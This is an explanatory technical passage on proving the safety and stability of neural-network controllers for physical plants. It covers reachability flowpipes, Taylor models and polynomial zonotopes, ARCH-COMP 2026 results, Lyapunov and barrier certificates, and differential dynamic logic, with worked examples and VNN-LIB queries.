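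Euler steps could approximate the continuous motion, with some error. With steps of 0.1 seconds, they place the braking lead car about half a metre too far ahead after 5 seconds, which makes the gap look larger than it is unless a similar error for the following car cancels it. Half a metre hardly matters here, because even a car that doesn't react has about 15 metres to spare, but it could change the verdict in a tighter case. A sound verdict needs guaranteed limits on the error of every step and on where the plant can be during the step.

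## How do tools check every moment of a time interval?

Tools for closed-loop problems compute a *flowpipe*, a sequence of sets that together contain every state the plant can be in at any moment up to the time horizon. If no part of the flowpipe touches the unsafe set, the plant is safe. If some part does, the result is inconclusive, because the sets over-approximate the reachable states and may touch the unsafe set even when no real path does.

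### One control period

A control period is the time between two readings of the state. The tool starts from the set of states that the plant may be in at a reading, then repeats four steps:

1. Bound the network's output over this set, for instance with bound propagation.
2. Enclose every path that the plant can follow until the next reading, for every output within those bounds.
3. Check that this enclosure does not touch the unsafe set.
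4. Use the states at the moment of the next reading as the new starting set.

Take the cart from the previous section, with starting positions from 0 to 0.1 and starting velocities from 0.5 to 1. Its controller reads the state once per second and sets the acceleration to u = −2·v. Suppose that positions of 0.4 or more are unsafe. In the first step, the tool finds that u lies between −2 and −1. During the first second, the cart's position is

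x(t) = x₀ + v₀·t + u·t²/2

If the tool only remembers the separate ranges of x₀, v₀ and u, it has to allow for the combination x₀ = 0.1, v₀ = 1 and u = −1. The position then reaches 0.6 after one second, so the tool can't prove safety. But this combination never occurs, because the controller only outputs −1 when the velocity is 0.5. If we substitute u = −2·v₀, the formula becomes

x(t) = x₀ + v₀·(t − t²)

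which is at most 0.35. This proves that the cart is safe throughout the first second.

The lost link between u and v does more damage with every period.

| Time (s) | True range of the velocity | Range if u is independent of v |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 |
| 1 | −1 to −0.5 | −1.5 to 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 to 1 | −1.5 to 3 |
| 3 | −1 to −0.5 | −7.5 to 6 |

The true range stays 0.5 wide, but the computed range triples in width every second. After ten seconds, it is almost 30,000 wide.

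Tools avoid this by describing the state and the control with the same variables. If e ranges from −1 to 1, the starting velocity is 0.75 + 0.25·e and the control is −1.5 − 0.5·e. Adding them gives a velocity of −0.75 − 0.25·e after one second, which covers exactly the true range. A larger network is rarely linear over the set, but methods such as CROWN can bound its output between two linear expressions in the state. The tool then carries forward a linear expression plus a small error.

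### Taylor models

The second step was easy for the cart because its motion has an exact formula. For most plants, the tool has to find guaranteed bounds without one. To see how, suppose dx/dt = −x, x starts at 2, and we want bounds on x over the next 0.1 units of time.

We first guess that x stays between 1.7 and 2.1. Its rate of change then lies between −2.1 and −1.7, so x can fall by at most 0.21 and cannot rise. It therefore stays between 1.79 and 2. This range lies inside the guessed range, which confirms the guess, because x would have to reach the edge of the guessed range before leaving it.

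We can now use a Taylor expansion, which approximates a path by a polynomial in time. For this equation, the second derivative of x equals x itself, so

x(t) = 2 − 2·t + c·t²/2

for some c between 1.79 and 2. At t = 0.1, this puts x between 1.8089 and 1.8100. The true value is about 1.8097. One more term in the expansion makes the range about 30 times narrower.

A *Taylor model* is a polynomial together with an interval that covers its error. Its bounds hold at every moment of the time step, so a tool can check the whole step at once. The polynomial can also include the starting state as a variable, which preserves the links between position, velocity and control.

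Two of the four tools in ARCH-COMP 2026 describe the plant this way. JuliaReach, an open-source Julia package, combines Taylor models with zonotopes for the network. CROWN-Reach, from the University of Illinois, combines Taylor models with the linear bounds that CROWN computes. JuliaReach lets the user set the highest powers of time and of the starting state separately. For the competition, its developers used up to the fifth power of time but only the first power of the state.

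A Taylor model can also give the state at a single moment. In the unicycle benchmark, the vehicle reaches its goal only at the end of the ten seconds. Sasaki and colleagues report that JuliaReach therefore substitutes t = 10 into the polynomial, which gives a smaller set than bounding the whole last time step.

### Polynomial zonotopes

CORA uses *polynomial zonotopes* for closed-loop problems, which can include powers and products of their shared variables. Ordinary zonotopes use only multiples of those variables, so they work well for linear calculations but less well for nonlinear ones such as air drag, which depends on the square of the speed.

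Suppose a velocity equals e, where e ranges from −1 to 1. An ordinary zonotope cannot include its square, e², as a term, so the tool must replace it with 0.5 + 0.5·e′, where e′ is a new variable independent of e. The true pairs of velocity and square lie on a curve, but the zonotope contains the whole rectangle around it, including impossible pairs such as a velocity of 0 with a square of 1.

A polynomial zonotope can include powers and products of the shared variables, so it can represent the curve. CORA can use these sets for both the network and the plant, and it can automatically refine its approximations of individual nodes when the sets become too large.

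### Interval embedding and the wrapping effect

The fourth tool, immrax, comes from the Georgia Institute of Technology. Its simpler method keeps only a lower and an upper bound for each state variable. It turns a plant with n variables into a larger system with 2·n variables, one for each bound. A single path of the larger system encloses all paths of the original. This *interval embedding* is very fast, but the enclosure is always a box.

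A box can be a poor fit even when the motion is simple. Consider a point that moves in a circle:

dx/dt = y
dy/dt = −x

Any set of starting points turns around the origin without changing its shape or size. Suppose the starting set is a square and the tool encloses it in a new box after every eighth of a turn. A square turned by 45 degrees needs a box about 1.41 times as wide. The tool then turns this larger box, including its empty corners, and encloses it again. After a full turn the true set is back where it started, but the box is 16 times as wide.

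This growth is called the *wrapping effect*. Shorter steps make it worse here, because the tool adds new corners more often. With steps of one degree, the box is about 480 times as wide after a full turn. In the interval embedding, the width in x grows at a rate equal to the width in y and vice versa, so both widths grow as eᵗ and are about 535 times as large after a full turn.

Zonotopes and Taylor models can rotate with the set, so they avoid the problem in this example. But in a closed loop, every control period adds new errors from the network and from the non-linear parts of the plant. Keeping all these errors separate would make the expressions unmanageable, so a tool has to merge some of them, and each merge adds states that cannot occur. The newer method in immrax replaces the box with a polytope, a set with flat faces, and uses a linear approximation of the motion around a central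 path.

Tools can also split the starting set and compute a flowpipe for each piece. Smaller pieces reduce the errors, but the number of pieces grows quickly with the number of state variables.

### Results from ARCH-COMP 2026

ARCH-COMP is a friendly competition that does not rank its entrants. Each tool's developers choose its settings for each benchmark, and the organisers run all tools on the same 64-core server. There are results for CORA on all 12 benchmarks, for CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach on 11 each, and for immrax on five. The table shows a selection of these results, with times in seconds. "Smaller set" means that the tool proved the requirement only for part of the starting set.

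| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | proved, 3.2 | proved, 2.9 | proved, 0.12 | proved, 0.49 |
| Quadrotor | proved, 33 | proved, 3,466 | – | smaller set, 9.5 |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" | unknown, 5.6 | proved, 67 | – | proved, 825 |
| Double pendulum, "more robust" | violated, 5.6 | violated, 1.2 | – | violated, 0.39 |
| Navigation, standard training | proved, 412 | proved, 135 | – | not proved |
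| Navigation, robust training | proved, 2.3 | proved, 22 | proved, 33 | proved, 7.6 |
| Cart and pole | smaller set, 227 | unknown, 6.5 | – | – |
| Spacecraft docking | unknown, 95 | – | – | smaller set, 7.5 |

All four tools proved the cruise control requirement within about three seconds. The requirement is mild enough that the tools could bound the actual gap and the required gap separately and check that the two ranges never overlap.

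The quadrotor is much harder. It has 12 state variables, and its controller has to bring it to an altitude between 0.94 and 1.06 and keep it there. CROWN-Reach divided the starting set into 1,024 subsets and took almost an hour, even though it processed them in parallel. CORA needed 33 seconds. JuliaReach succeeded only after its developers reduced the range of each of the six uncertain variables to a hundredth of its width, which leaves a trillionth of the original volume.

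On the double pendulum, CORA failed to prove or disprove the requirement for one of the controllers. CROWN-Reach proved the requirement by splitting the starting set into 225 subsets, and JuliaReach used 72. The best method therefore depends on the plant, and it is worth trying several on a new problem.

The names of the two pendulum controllers are misleading, and the results don't show which controller is better because each had a different requirement. The one that the benchmark calls "more robust" violated its requirement, which limited all angles and angular velocities to between −1.5 and 1.5. The other controller's requirement allowed values from −1.7 to 2.

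The navigation benchmark has two controllers with the same task and structure, so their results can be compared. One was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, and the other was trained on whole sets of possible states instead of single points. CORA proved the second controller safe about 180 times as fast as the first, and JuliaReach could prove only the second safe. People who need a proof may therefore gain more from changing how they train the controller than from using a better verifier.

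A "proved" entry can also rely on a simplification that the entry doesn't show. JuliaReach treats the disturbance in the unicycle benchmark as an unknown constant, so its proof does not cover a disturbance that changes during the ten seconds.

### Why the networks are so small

The controllers in ARCH-COMP have at most about a thousand nodes and five hidden layers, and none has more than 12 inputs. The docking controller has two hidden layers of 256 nodes and about 68,000 parameters. VGGNet16, the largest network in VNN-COMP, has about 2,000 times as many parameters and roughly 150,000 inputs.

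The comparison is a little unfair to the closed-loop tools, because a VNN-COMP query runs the network once, while the quadrotor's controller runs 50 times and errors carry over from each run to the next. In the cart and pole benchmark, the controller runs every 0.02 seconds for ten seconds, or 500 times. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that most tools fail on it because of this high frequency. CORA solved it only after its developers reduced each range in the starting set to 40 per cent of its width, which left about 2.6 per cent of the set's volume.

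### Why docking remains unsolved

In the docking benchmark, one spacecraft approaches another and has to slow down as it gets closer. At every moment for 40 seconds, its speed must satisfy

speed ≤ 0.2 + 0.002054·distance

The problem is hard even though the plant's equations are linear and the controller is fairly small. The organisers attribute the difficulty to the requirement, which is the only non-linear one in the competition. It is non-linear because speed and distance both involve square roots of sums of squares.

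This is probably only part of the explanation, because tools can handle non-linear conditions. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024), for example, adds linear approximations to them, and JuliaReach proved the same non-linear requirement when its developers halved the range of starting velocities.

The starting set leaves almost no room for error. Each position coordinate ranges from 70 to 106, and each velocity component from −0.28 to 0.28. In the worst corner, the distance is about 99, so the speed limit is 0.403, and the actual speed is 0.396. An enclosure that overestimates the speed by just two per cent will touch the unsafe set before the spacecraft has moved. Halving the velocity range lowers the highest starting speed to 0.198, which leaves plenty of room for overestimation.

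CORA had the further problem that its enclosure grew out of control over the 40 seconds, although its simulations looked stable. Splitting the starting set should help with both problems, but the set has four uncertain variables, and the tool would need very small pieces near the worst corner.

### When the model of feedback changes the verdict

The single pendulum is a ball on a rod, and a motor at the pivot controls its angle. The angle, measured from upright, starts between 1 and 1.175 and must stay between 0 and 1 from half a second to one second after the start. The benchmark specifies a sample-and-hold controller that reads the state every 0.05 seconds. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all proved that the pendulum meets the requirement with this controller.

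immrax, which assumes continuous feedback, found a violation in 0.03 seconds. Under this assumption, a simulation from the upper corner of the starting set is still above 1 after half a second.

The controller that reacts faster does worse, possibly because a held output is based on a slightly earlier state, when the angle was larger, so the motor pushes a little harder. A delay of at most 0.05 seconds changes the verdict, which suggests that the requirement holds only narrowly. An engineer should be cautious about such a proof, since the timing of a real controller also varies a little.

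The results for attitude control, in which a controller turns a rigid body, are less clear. Three tools proved that the body avoids the unsafe set. For the fourth, immrax, the results table in the 2026 report lists a violation, but according to the text, the tool verified the benchmark. The report's closing discussion and *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) both name attitude control as a case where continuous feedback can change the outcome. This makes the table more likely to be right but doesn't settle the question.

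The short times for immrax in the other benchmarks also need careful interpretation. Its 0.12 seconds for cruise control is for a car with continuous feedback, so it isn't directly comparable to the other tools' times.

### Replacing the controller with linear models

When a controller acts very often, it can be more useful to model its feedback as continuous. A tool that follows every control period does more work and accumulates more error as the frequency rises. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak, 2024) avoids the separate periods by replacing the network with simple linear formulas.

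Their example is the taxiing aircraft from the LinearizeNN benchmark. The state consists of the aircraft's distance p from the centre line and its heading θ, which follow

dp/dt = 5·sin(θ)
dθ/dt = tan(φ)

where φ is the steering angle. A network estimates p and θ from a camera image, and the controller steers by φ = −0.74·p − 0.44·θ. A generative model stands in for the camera. It produces an image of 8 by 16 pixels from the state and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings.

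The method divides the possible states into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells and treats each cell as follows:

1. Simulate paths from random states in the cell, and draw a box around their start and end points. Enlarge this box, in case the simulations missed the most extreme paths.
2. Fit a linear formula for the steering angle to the network's outputs in the box.
3. Find the largest differences between the network and the formula in both directions. These become the error margin.
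4. Use CORA to compute which cells the aircraft can reach in one time step if it steers by the formula plus any error within the margin.
5. Check that the aircraft stays inside the box during the whole step. If it might leave, enlarge the box and start again.

The result is a map of which cells can lead to which others. To find the unsafe cells, the program starts from the states in which the aircraft has left the runway and works backwards through the map. Because the map doesn't depend on time, this covers journeys of any length.

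For comparison, the team also ran a version of the method with a fixed number of readings per second.

| Readings per second | Cells from which the aircraft provably stays on the runway |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 89% |
| 10 | 76% |
| 100 | 0% |
| Continuous | 84% |
| Continuous, margins 10% wider | 83% |

A controller that reacts 100 times per second should steer better than one that reacts once per second, but the analysis can't prove anything about the faster one. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues attribute this to error that builds up at every step. In a hundredth of a second, the aircraft moves at most five centimetres, while a cell is at least 15 centimetres wide. An aircraft near the edge of its cell may cross into the next one, and the map then treats it as if it could be anywhere in that next cell, including at the far edge. In the map, it can therefore cross a whole cell at every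 step, which is a form of the wrapping effect.

### Checking the margin with ordinary queries

The 83 per cent figure depends on the error margins being correct. If the network ever differs from the formula by more than the margin, the map may be missing a route to an unsafe cell. Each margin therefore needs its own proof. An ordinary verifier can check the margins because they concern only the network, while CORA handles the differential equations.

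Suppose the formula for one cell is −0.74·p − 0.44·θ and the margin is 0.05 in both directions. These numbers are only an illustration. In VNN-LIB 2.0, a violation looks like this, where `X` contains p, θ and the two numbers for the surroundings, and `Y` is the steering angle:

```
(assert (or
  (< Y[0,0] (+ (* -0.74 X[0,0])
               (* -0.44 X[0,1]) -0.05))
  (> Y[0,0] (+ (* -0.74 X[0,0])
               (* -0.44 X[0,1]) 0.05))))
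```

This was not possible in version 1.0, because the limits on the output depend on the input. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues added a connection that copies the network's inputs to its output, so that α,β-CROWN could compare the two.

α,β-CROWN and nnenum neither proved the margin nor found a counterexample for about 80 per cent of the cells. Most of α,β-CROWN's queries timed out, even with a 12-hour limit, while nnenum mostly stopped with an error. Among the remaining cells, most margins held, but a few counterexamples exceeded the margin by around 5 per cent. The team then widened all margins by 10 per cent, which lowered the share of safe cells from 84 to 83 per cent.

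So the result shows that the aircraft stays on the runway from 83 per cent of the cells if all the margins hold. For most cells, nobody had proved in 2024 that they do. The wider margins make it more plausible that they hold, but the known counterexamples come from the cells that the tools could handle, and the other cells may contain larger counterexamples.

The team then turned these checks into the LinearizeNN benchmark. Ladner and colleagues describe the combined generator and controller as a network with four inputs and about 203,000 parameters. The competition's 60 queries have an average time limit of 15 minutes. A complete proof for the aircraft would need a query for each of the 16,384 cells. At 15 minutes each, these queries could take up to 171 days on one machine, although the work would be easy to divide among many machines.

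CROWN-Reach also replaces the network with linear expressions and an error, but it doesn't need this extra check because it computes them with CROWN, which guarantees that they contain the network's output. A formula fitted to samples may follow the network more closely, but it needs a separate proof that may be very difficult.

### Why there is no standard file for these problems

A VNN-COMP entrant gets two machine-readable files. An ARCH-COMP entrant gets the plant as a MATLAB function or something similar, the controller in several formats including ONNX, and the requirement in a plain text file. Sasaki and colleagues say this has been more convenient so far because participants can easily copy the equations into their own tools.

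The parts of a problem description have barely changed over the years. *ReachNN* (2019) described each example by an equation, a control step, a number of steps, a starting set and a goal set. But someone still has to translate the description by hand for every tool, and a description in words and formulas can contain mistakes that a program would have caught.

The 2026 report contains several apparent inconsistencies. In VerticalCAS, the benchmark about aircraft that climb or descend to avoid each other, the time until the aircraft meet decreases by one every second according to the text, but the formula adds one. The list of advisories includes "Descend at least 1500 ft/s", which is faster than sound, so the unit is presumably feet per minute. The unit matters because the pilot's permitted accelerations depend on whether the aircraft already complies. The description of attitude control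 first requires the body to avoid the unsafe set, then says the aim is to show that this requirement does not hold.

The organisers would like a standard similar to VNN-LIB that states the starting set and the type of property. They also suggest a single file that describes how the controller and plant connect, how often the controller acts, and what the system must do. They hope this would make it easier for new tools to enter and for the competition to run automatically.

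Such a file would have to include even small details of the connection. In the unicycle benchmark, for example, the controller's commands are the network's outputs minus 20. The cruise control network takes the distance between the cars, which has to be computed as the difference between two state variables. The file would also have to specify whether the controller holds its output between readings and whether a disturbance can change over time.

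Much of the language for this already exists. *Temporal logics* extend ordinary logic with statements about time. Signal temporal logic, which researchers use widely for control systems, has the operators G for "always" and F for "eventually", each with a time interval. The cruise control requirement becomes

G[0,5] (x_lead − x_follow ≥ 10 + 1.4·v_follow)

and the unicycle's requirement to reach its goal is F[0,10] (state in goal). The operators also combine. For example, F[0,8] G[0,2] (state in goal) means that within eight seconds the system reaches the goal and then stays there for at least two more. A temporal logic describes only the requirement, so the plant and the controller need a format of their own.

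Formats for *hybrid systems*, which combine continuous motion with sudden changes, come close to providing one. One example is SpaceEx's XML format, which several other verification tools can read or convert. In such a format, the cart needs two extra variables: its current control u and a clock c that measures the time since the last reading.

```
dx/dt = v    dv/dt = u    du/dt = 0    dc/dt = 1

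when c = 1:  u := N(x, v)  and  c := 0
```

The first line describes the motion between readings, and the second describes what happens at a reading. At the start, u must also equal N(x, v). These conditions describe sample-and-hold control exactly, which distinguishes it from continuous feedback.

These formats have no way to specify that N is the network in a particular ONNX file. Writing out the cruise control network as formulas would take about 100 nested expressions and create the kind of translated copy that VNN-LIB avoids. VNN-LIB 2.0 already has declarations that link a query to ONNX files, and Roy and colleagues have defined exactly what they mean. A closed-loop standard could reuse these declarations and add the differential equations, the timing and the temporal requirement.

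## Can a single query guarantee safety or stability for all time?

A flowpipe covers a limited time, such as the 5 seconds of the cruise control problem. But a car has to keep its distance however long the trip lasts, and a hovering drone has to keep hovering. To prove such requirements, engineers look for a *certificate function*, which assigns a number V(x) to every state x. If V meets a suitable condition at each state in a region, every path that starts there stays safe for all time or settles down. The condition involves one state at a time, so a verifier can check it without following any path.

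### Stability: a quantity that always falls

A ball rolling in a bowl loses energy to friction until it comes to rest at the bottom. We know this without calculating its path, because the energy can only fall. In 1892 the mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov turned this idea into a general method.

Suppose the plant and its controller together follow dx/dt = F(x), and x = 0 is an *equilibrium*, a state in which nothing changes. A Lyapunov function V has two properties in a region around it:

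V(0) = 0, and V(x) > 0 at every other state
dV/dt = ∇V(x)·F(x) < 0 at every state other than 0

The gradient ∇V(x) gives the slope of V in each coordinate direction. Multiplying each slope by the state's velocity in that direction and adding the results gives the rate of change of V. This requires the differential equation but not its solution.

We can show that the two properties imply stability by choosing a level ρ low enough that the states with V below ρ form a bounded set inside the region. A path that starts in this set cannot leave it, because V would have to rise to ρ. V also cannot stay above any positive level c. Between c and its starting value, V falls at some minimum rate m > 0 (assuming V and F are smooth), so it drops below c in finite time. This is true for every positive c, so the path approaches 0. The states whose paths approach 0 make up the *region of attraction*, and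 we have proved that it contains the set V < ρ.

A violation is a single state in the region X:

∃ x in X, x ≠ 0: V(x) ≤ 0 or ∇V(x)·F(x) ≥ 0

This has the form of an ordinary query, with no time variable and no "for every".

### Safety: a level that no path crosses

A safe path doesn't have to settle anywhere, but it must never enter the unsafe set U. A barrier function B separates the starting set X₀ from U. It is at most 0 on X₀, positive on U, and falling wherever it equals 0. To reach U, a path would have to rise from B ≤ 0 to B > 0. At the moment it crosses, B equals 0 and cannot be falling, which contradicts the third condition. There are three searches for a violating state:

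∃ x in X₀: B(x) > 0
∃ x in U: B(x) ≤ 0
∃ x: B(x) = 0 and ∇B(x)·F(x) ≥ 0

If all three searches return unsat, the plant is safe forever. The third search covers only the boundary, so paths may move freely on the safe side of it.

### Why queries leave out the equilibrium

V isn't falling at the equilibrium, so the strict condition fails there and holds only by a tiny margin nearby. If V = x² and dx/dt = −x, V falls at a rate of 2·x², which is only 0.0002 at x = 0.01. A verifier with an error of 0.001 in its bounds cannot prove that this rate is positive. Splitting the region tightens the bounds, but the box that contains the equilibrium always contains a point with no margin.

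The usual remedy is to leave out a small region around the equilibrium. The proof then shows that the plant gets close to the equilibrium but not that it converges to it exactly, though getting close is often enough in practice.

### From rates of change to steps

The two stability and safety benchmarks in VNN-COMP use another version of these conditions. They describe the plant in steps, as x(k + 1) = f(x(k)), where f includes the controller. For stability, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, require

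V(f(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x)

at every state in a chosen box where V is below ρ, with κ a small positive constant. The next state must also lie in the box. V then shrinks by at least the same fraction at every step. With κ = 0.1, it falls below 1 per cent of its starting value within 44 steps.

This version probably appeals to benchmark designers because V(f(x)) is just a longer network. Checking V's rate of change would require the slopes of V, which VNN-LIB has no notation for.

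The requirement V > 0 needs no query, because the formula for V guarantees it. In one design, V is the absolute difference between a network's outputs at x and at the equilibrium, plus a term that is positive everywhere except at the equilibrium.

Their main improvement is to prove stability over a larger region. Earlier methods required V to fall throughout the box, then kept only the largest set V < ρ that fits inside it. Yang, Dai and colleagues check the condition only where V is below ρ, and allow the box to cut off part of that set. Their example has two coordinates that each follow x(k + 1) = x(k) + 0.1·u, with u = −x and V equal to the sum of the squares. Each step multiplies both coordinates by 0.9, so every point of the square from −1 to 1 stays in the square and approaches 0. The older method proves this only for the circle inscribed in the square, which covers 79 per cent of the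 square's area.

### LSNC-ReLU: rings around a hovering drone

In the LSNC-ReLU benchmark, a drone that moves in a vertical plane has to hover. Its six state variables describe its position, tilt and their rates of change. According to Ladner and colleagues, the benchmark's proposers trained the controller and V with the method from *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2024). That method uses the condition on the next state rather than the one on the derivative. A small ReLU network replaces the drone's equations.

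Each query covers a ring of states, c₁ < V(x) < c₂, with randomly chosen limits. The inner limit excludes the equilibrium. An unsat verdict means that V falls in the next step from every state in the ring. This alone doesn't prove stability, because the next state may lie inside the inner limit, which the query doesn't cover. A full proof needs rings that together cover every level from a small inner one up to ρ. It also needs a check that no step from the innermost states leaves the proved set.

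The whole network has just 275 parameters, yet only two tools proved any of its 80 queries in 2026. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each proved 68 and found counterexamples for the other 12, with about half a minute per query. By contrast, four tools proved at least 15 of the 18 queries for VGGNet16, which has 138 million parameters. A stability query is hard because the condition has to hold over a large region instead of a small box around one image.

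### cersyve: a set the plant never leaves

The cersyve benchmark, which comes from *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), checks a discrete version of the barrier condition. The safety requirement is h(x) ≤ 0, where h might be the required minimum distance to an obstacle minus the actual distance. The ideal V(x) is the largest value that h reaches on the whole future path from x, so the plant stays safe forever if V(x) ≤ 0.

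A trained network only approximates this ideal. On the double integrator, the same plant as the cart, the first version of the network marked too many states as safe. But V doesn't have to be exact to be useful. It is enough that both of these searches find nothing:

∃ x: V(x) ≤ 0 and h(x) > 0
∃ x: V(x) ≤ 0 and V(f(x)) > 0

The first condition ensures that every state in the set V ≤ 0 is safe, and the second ensures that the system's next state is also in the set. Repeating the argument shows that every later state is in the set, and therefore safe.

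The competition's networks already contain the plant, the controller and the safety requirement. The input region is the entire bounded state space, which has two to six variables, and Ladner and colleagues describe the output conditions as two inequalities. The argument assumes that the plant cannot leave the bounded space. Shi and colleagues check this assumption explicitly for stability, but the two conditions above do not cover it.

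In 2026, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and NeuralSAT solved all 12 queries, with six proofs and six counterexamples. Each control task includes one network from before fine-tuning and one from after, so the even split probably means that the fine-tuned networks passed and the others failed.

### One controller, three verdicts

A proof about steps applies to a real plant only if f gives the true next state. A plant with one variable shows how much can go wrong:

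dx/dt = x + u, with u = −2·x and V = x²

Without the controller, x grows exponentially. With continuous feedback, dx/dt = −x and dV/dt = −2·x², so V proves that the system is stable.

With sample-and-hold, let h be the time between readings. The forward Euler method predicts the next state as

x + h·(x − 2·x) = (1 − h)·x

For the true next state, we solve dx/dt = x + u with u fixed. After a time h, the solution is eʰ·x + (eʰ − 1)·u, and substituting u = −2·x gives

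(2 − eʰ)·x

The table shows the number that multiplies x in each period. The system is stable if this number lies between −1 and 1.

| Time between readings, h | Continuous feedback | Euler model | Sample-and-hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0 | −0.72 |
| 1.5 | 0.22 | −0.50 | −2.48 |
| 2.5 | 0.08 | −1.50 | −10.18 |

At h = 1.5, the Euler model divides V by 4 at each step, so the certificate passes. The real system multiplies V by about 6. Starting from x = 1, its state is −2.48, 6.16 and −15.3 at the next three readings. The real system becomes unstable when h exceeds ln 3, or about 1.10, while the Euler model remains stable until h reaches 2. Between these values, a proof can correctly show that the model is stable even though the real system is unstable. The proof for continuous feedback doesn't detect this instability either, because it passes for every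 h.

In VNN-LIB 2.0, the only difference is two numbers. This query checks the Euler model at h = 1.5 on a ring where V lies between 0.01 and 1. As before, it omits the version line.

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [1,1])
  (declare-output U real [1,1]))

; ring: V between 0.01 and 1
(assert (>= (* X[0,0] X[0,0]) 0.01))
(assert (<= (* X[0,0] X[0,0]) 1.0))

; violation: V does not fall in one step
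(assert (>=
  (* (+ (* 2.5 X[0,0]) (* 1.5 U[0,0]))
     (+ (* 2.5 X[0,0]) (* 1.5 U[0,0])))
  (* X[0,0] X[0,0])))
```

The verdict is unsat. If we replace 2.5 and 1.5 with 4.48 and 3.48, which come from the exact solution, the verdict becomes sat and every state in the ring is a counterexample. The verifier cannot check which pair of numbers describes the real plant.

### What the benchmark proofs say about real plants

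A proof for either benchmark is therefore about a model that moves in steps. An LSNC-ReLU proof also needs a bound on the error of the network that replaces the drone's equations. Even a good bound wouldn't help close to the equilibrium, where V falls by less than any fixed error, so at best the proof would show that the drone gets close to its hovering position and stays there.

The same question arises for cersyve. The method of Yang, Hu and colleagues requires the plant, the controller and the safety requirement to be piecewise linear, and they leave the non-linear case to future work. For a non-linear plant, a proof about a piecewise linear approximation needs a separate bound on the approximation error.

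The state's behavior between readings matters more for safety than for stability. If the state approaches 0 at the readings, it normally does so between them too, because a state close to equilibrium cannot move far in one period. Checking safety only at the readings isn't enough, as the cart example showed.

### Training a controller that is easier to prove

V and the controller are usually both networks, trained together. Training typically repeats two steps: search for states that violate the condition, then train on them. Yang, Dai and colleagues use gradient searches that take little compute, and run the verifier only at the end. But even when the search finds no more violations, the verifier's bounds may still be loose, which can make the final proof slow.

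CT-BaB, the method of Shi and colleagues, trains on the bounds themselves. It measures the violation at a state x by

g(x) = min(ρ − V(x), D(x) + E(x))

where D(x) is how far V(f(x)) exceeds the permitted (1 − κ)·V(x), and E(x) is how far the next state lies outside the box. Both are 0 if there is no excess. So g(x) is positive only if x is inside the claimed region and breaks a condition. Training then works as follows:

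1. Divide the whole box into smaller boxes, 46,336 of them for the drone with six variables.
2. Compute an upper bound on g over each small box, and adjust the networks to lower the bounds that are above 0. A gradient search for actual violations guides the training too.
3. After each pass, split every box that still has a bound above 0, choosing the direction that helps most.
4. Give the final boxes to α,β-CROWN, which splits the unproved ones further.

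The drone ended up with 29 million boxes. Training left 4.4 per cent of them unproved, and α,β-CROWN then proved the rest.

The table compares the two methods on some of the tested systems. The sixth column gives an estimate of how much of the box the proved region fills, based on the volumes Shi and colleagues report. The pendulum and path tracking systems both use the tighter of two limits on the controller.

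| System | Variables | Proof time, Yang, Dai and colleagues | Proof time, CT-BaB | Increase in proved region | Share of box, CT-BaB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 25 s | 2.2 s | 2.4 times | 79% |
| Path tracking | 2 | 34 s | 3.6 s | 1.3 times | 39% |
| Cart and pole | 4 | – | 2.7 s | – | 8% |
| Drone | 6 | 1.1 hours | 49 s | 16 times | 1% |
| Drone with distance sensor | 8 | 8.9 hours | 0.8 hours | 164 times | 0.1% |

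In the last row, the controller receives only distances from a laser sensor, so the state also includes errors in its estimate of the drone's position. The proof required checking 2.7 billion boxes. Without the boxes from training, α,β-CROWN had not finished after 12 hours.

These are large improvements, but the proofs cover little of the box once there are more variables (last column). This is partly because a ball that just fits inside a cube fills less of it as the number of dimensions grows, from 79 per cent in two dimensions to 8 per cent in six and under 2 per cent in eight. The drone's proved region still fills a share of its box well below these figures.

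Faster verification helps too. Kaulen and colleagues report that Clip-and-Verify can more than halve the time needed to verify Lyapunov functions. But scaling to systems with more variables remains a serious obstacle. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only systems with few variables, and that verification may still fail after training.

### Proving the plant once and the network separately

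*Differential dynamic logic* handles continuous time without converting it to discrete steps. It is a language for proofs about programs that mix computer instructions with differential equations. The formula [α]ψ means that ψ holds after every possible run of the program α. A proof can cover any number of control periods, and it doesn't need a formula for the solution of the differential equations.

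In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer use such proofs to choose what to ask about the network. They start from a *control envelope*, a rule that lists the permitted actions in each state and leaves the choice among them open. The method has three steps:

1. Prove, with the theorem prover KeYmaera X, that every controller inside the envelope keeps the plant safe for all time. The proof also provides an *invariant*, a set of states that the plant then never leaves.
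2. Derive a formula for the permitted actions. A program called ModelPlex does this automatically.
3. Ask a verifier whether there is a state in the invariant where the network chooses an action that the formula forbids.

If the answer is unsat, a theorem in the paper guarantees that the network keeps the plant safe forever. The third step is an open-loop query about one decision, like those for ACAS Xu, but here the first step proves that the plant stays safe as long as every decision is permitted.

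Their running example is a car that approaches another car driving at constant speed. A simplified version shows what the query looks like. Let p be the gap in metres, s the speed at which the car is closing in, and 5 m/s² the strongest braking. The car can still avoid a collision if p > s²/10, which serves as the invariant. If the controller acts at least every T seconds, and the car is still closing in after that time, an acceleration a is permitted if

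p − s·T − a·T²/2 > (s + a·T)²/10

The left side is the gap after T seconds, and the right side is the distance the car then needs to stop. With p = 12, s = 10 and T = 0.5, full braking leaves 7.6 metres and the car needs 5.6, so the inequality allows full braking. Accelerating at 2 m/s² leaves 6.75 metres and the car needs 12.1, so the inequality rules it out. The query searches for a state with p > s²/10 in which the network's choice of a breaks this inequality. The result covers every moment between readings because the formula comes from the car's continuous motion.

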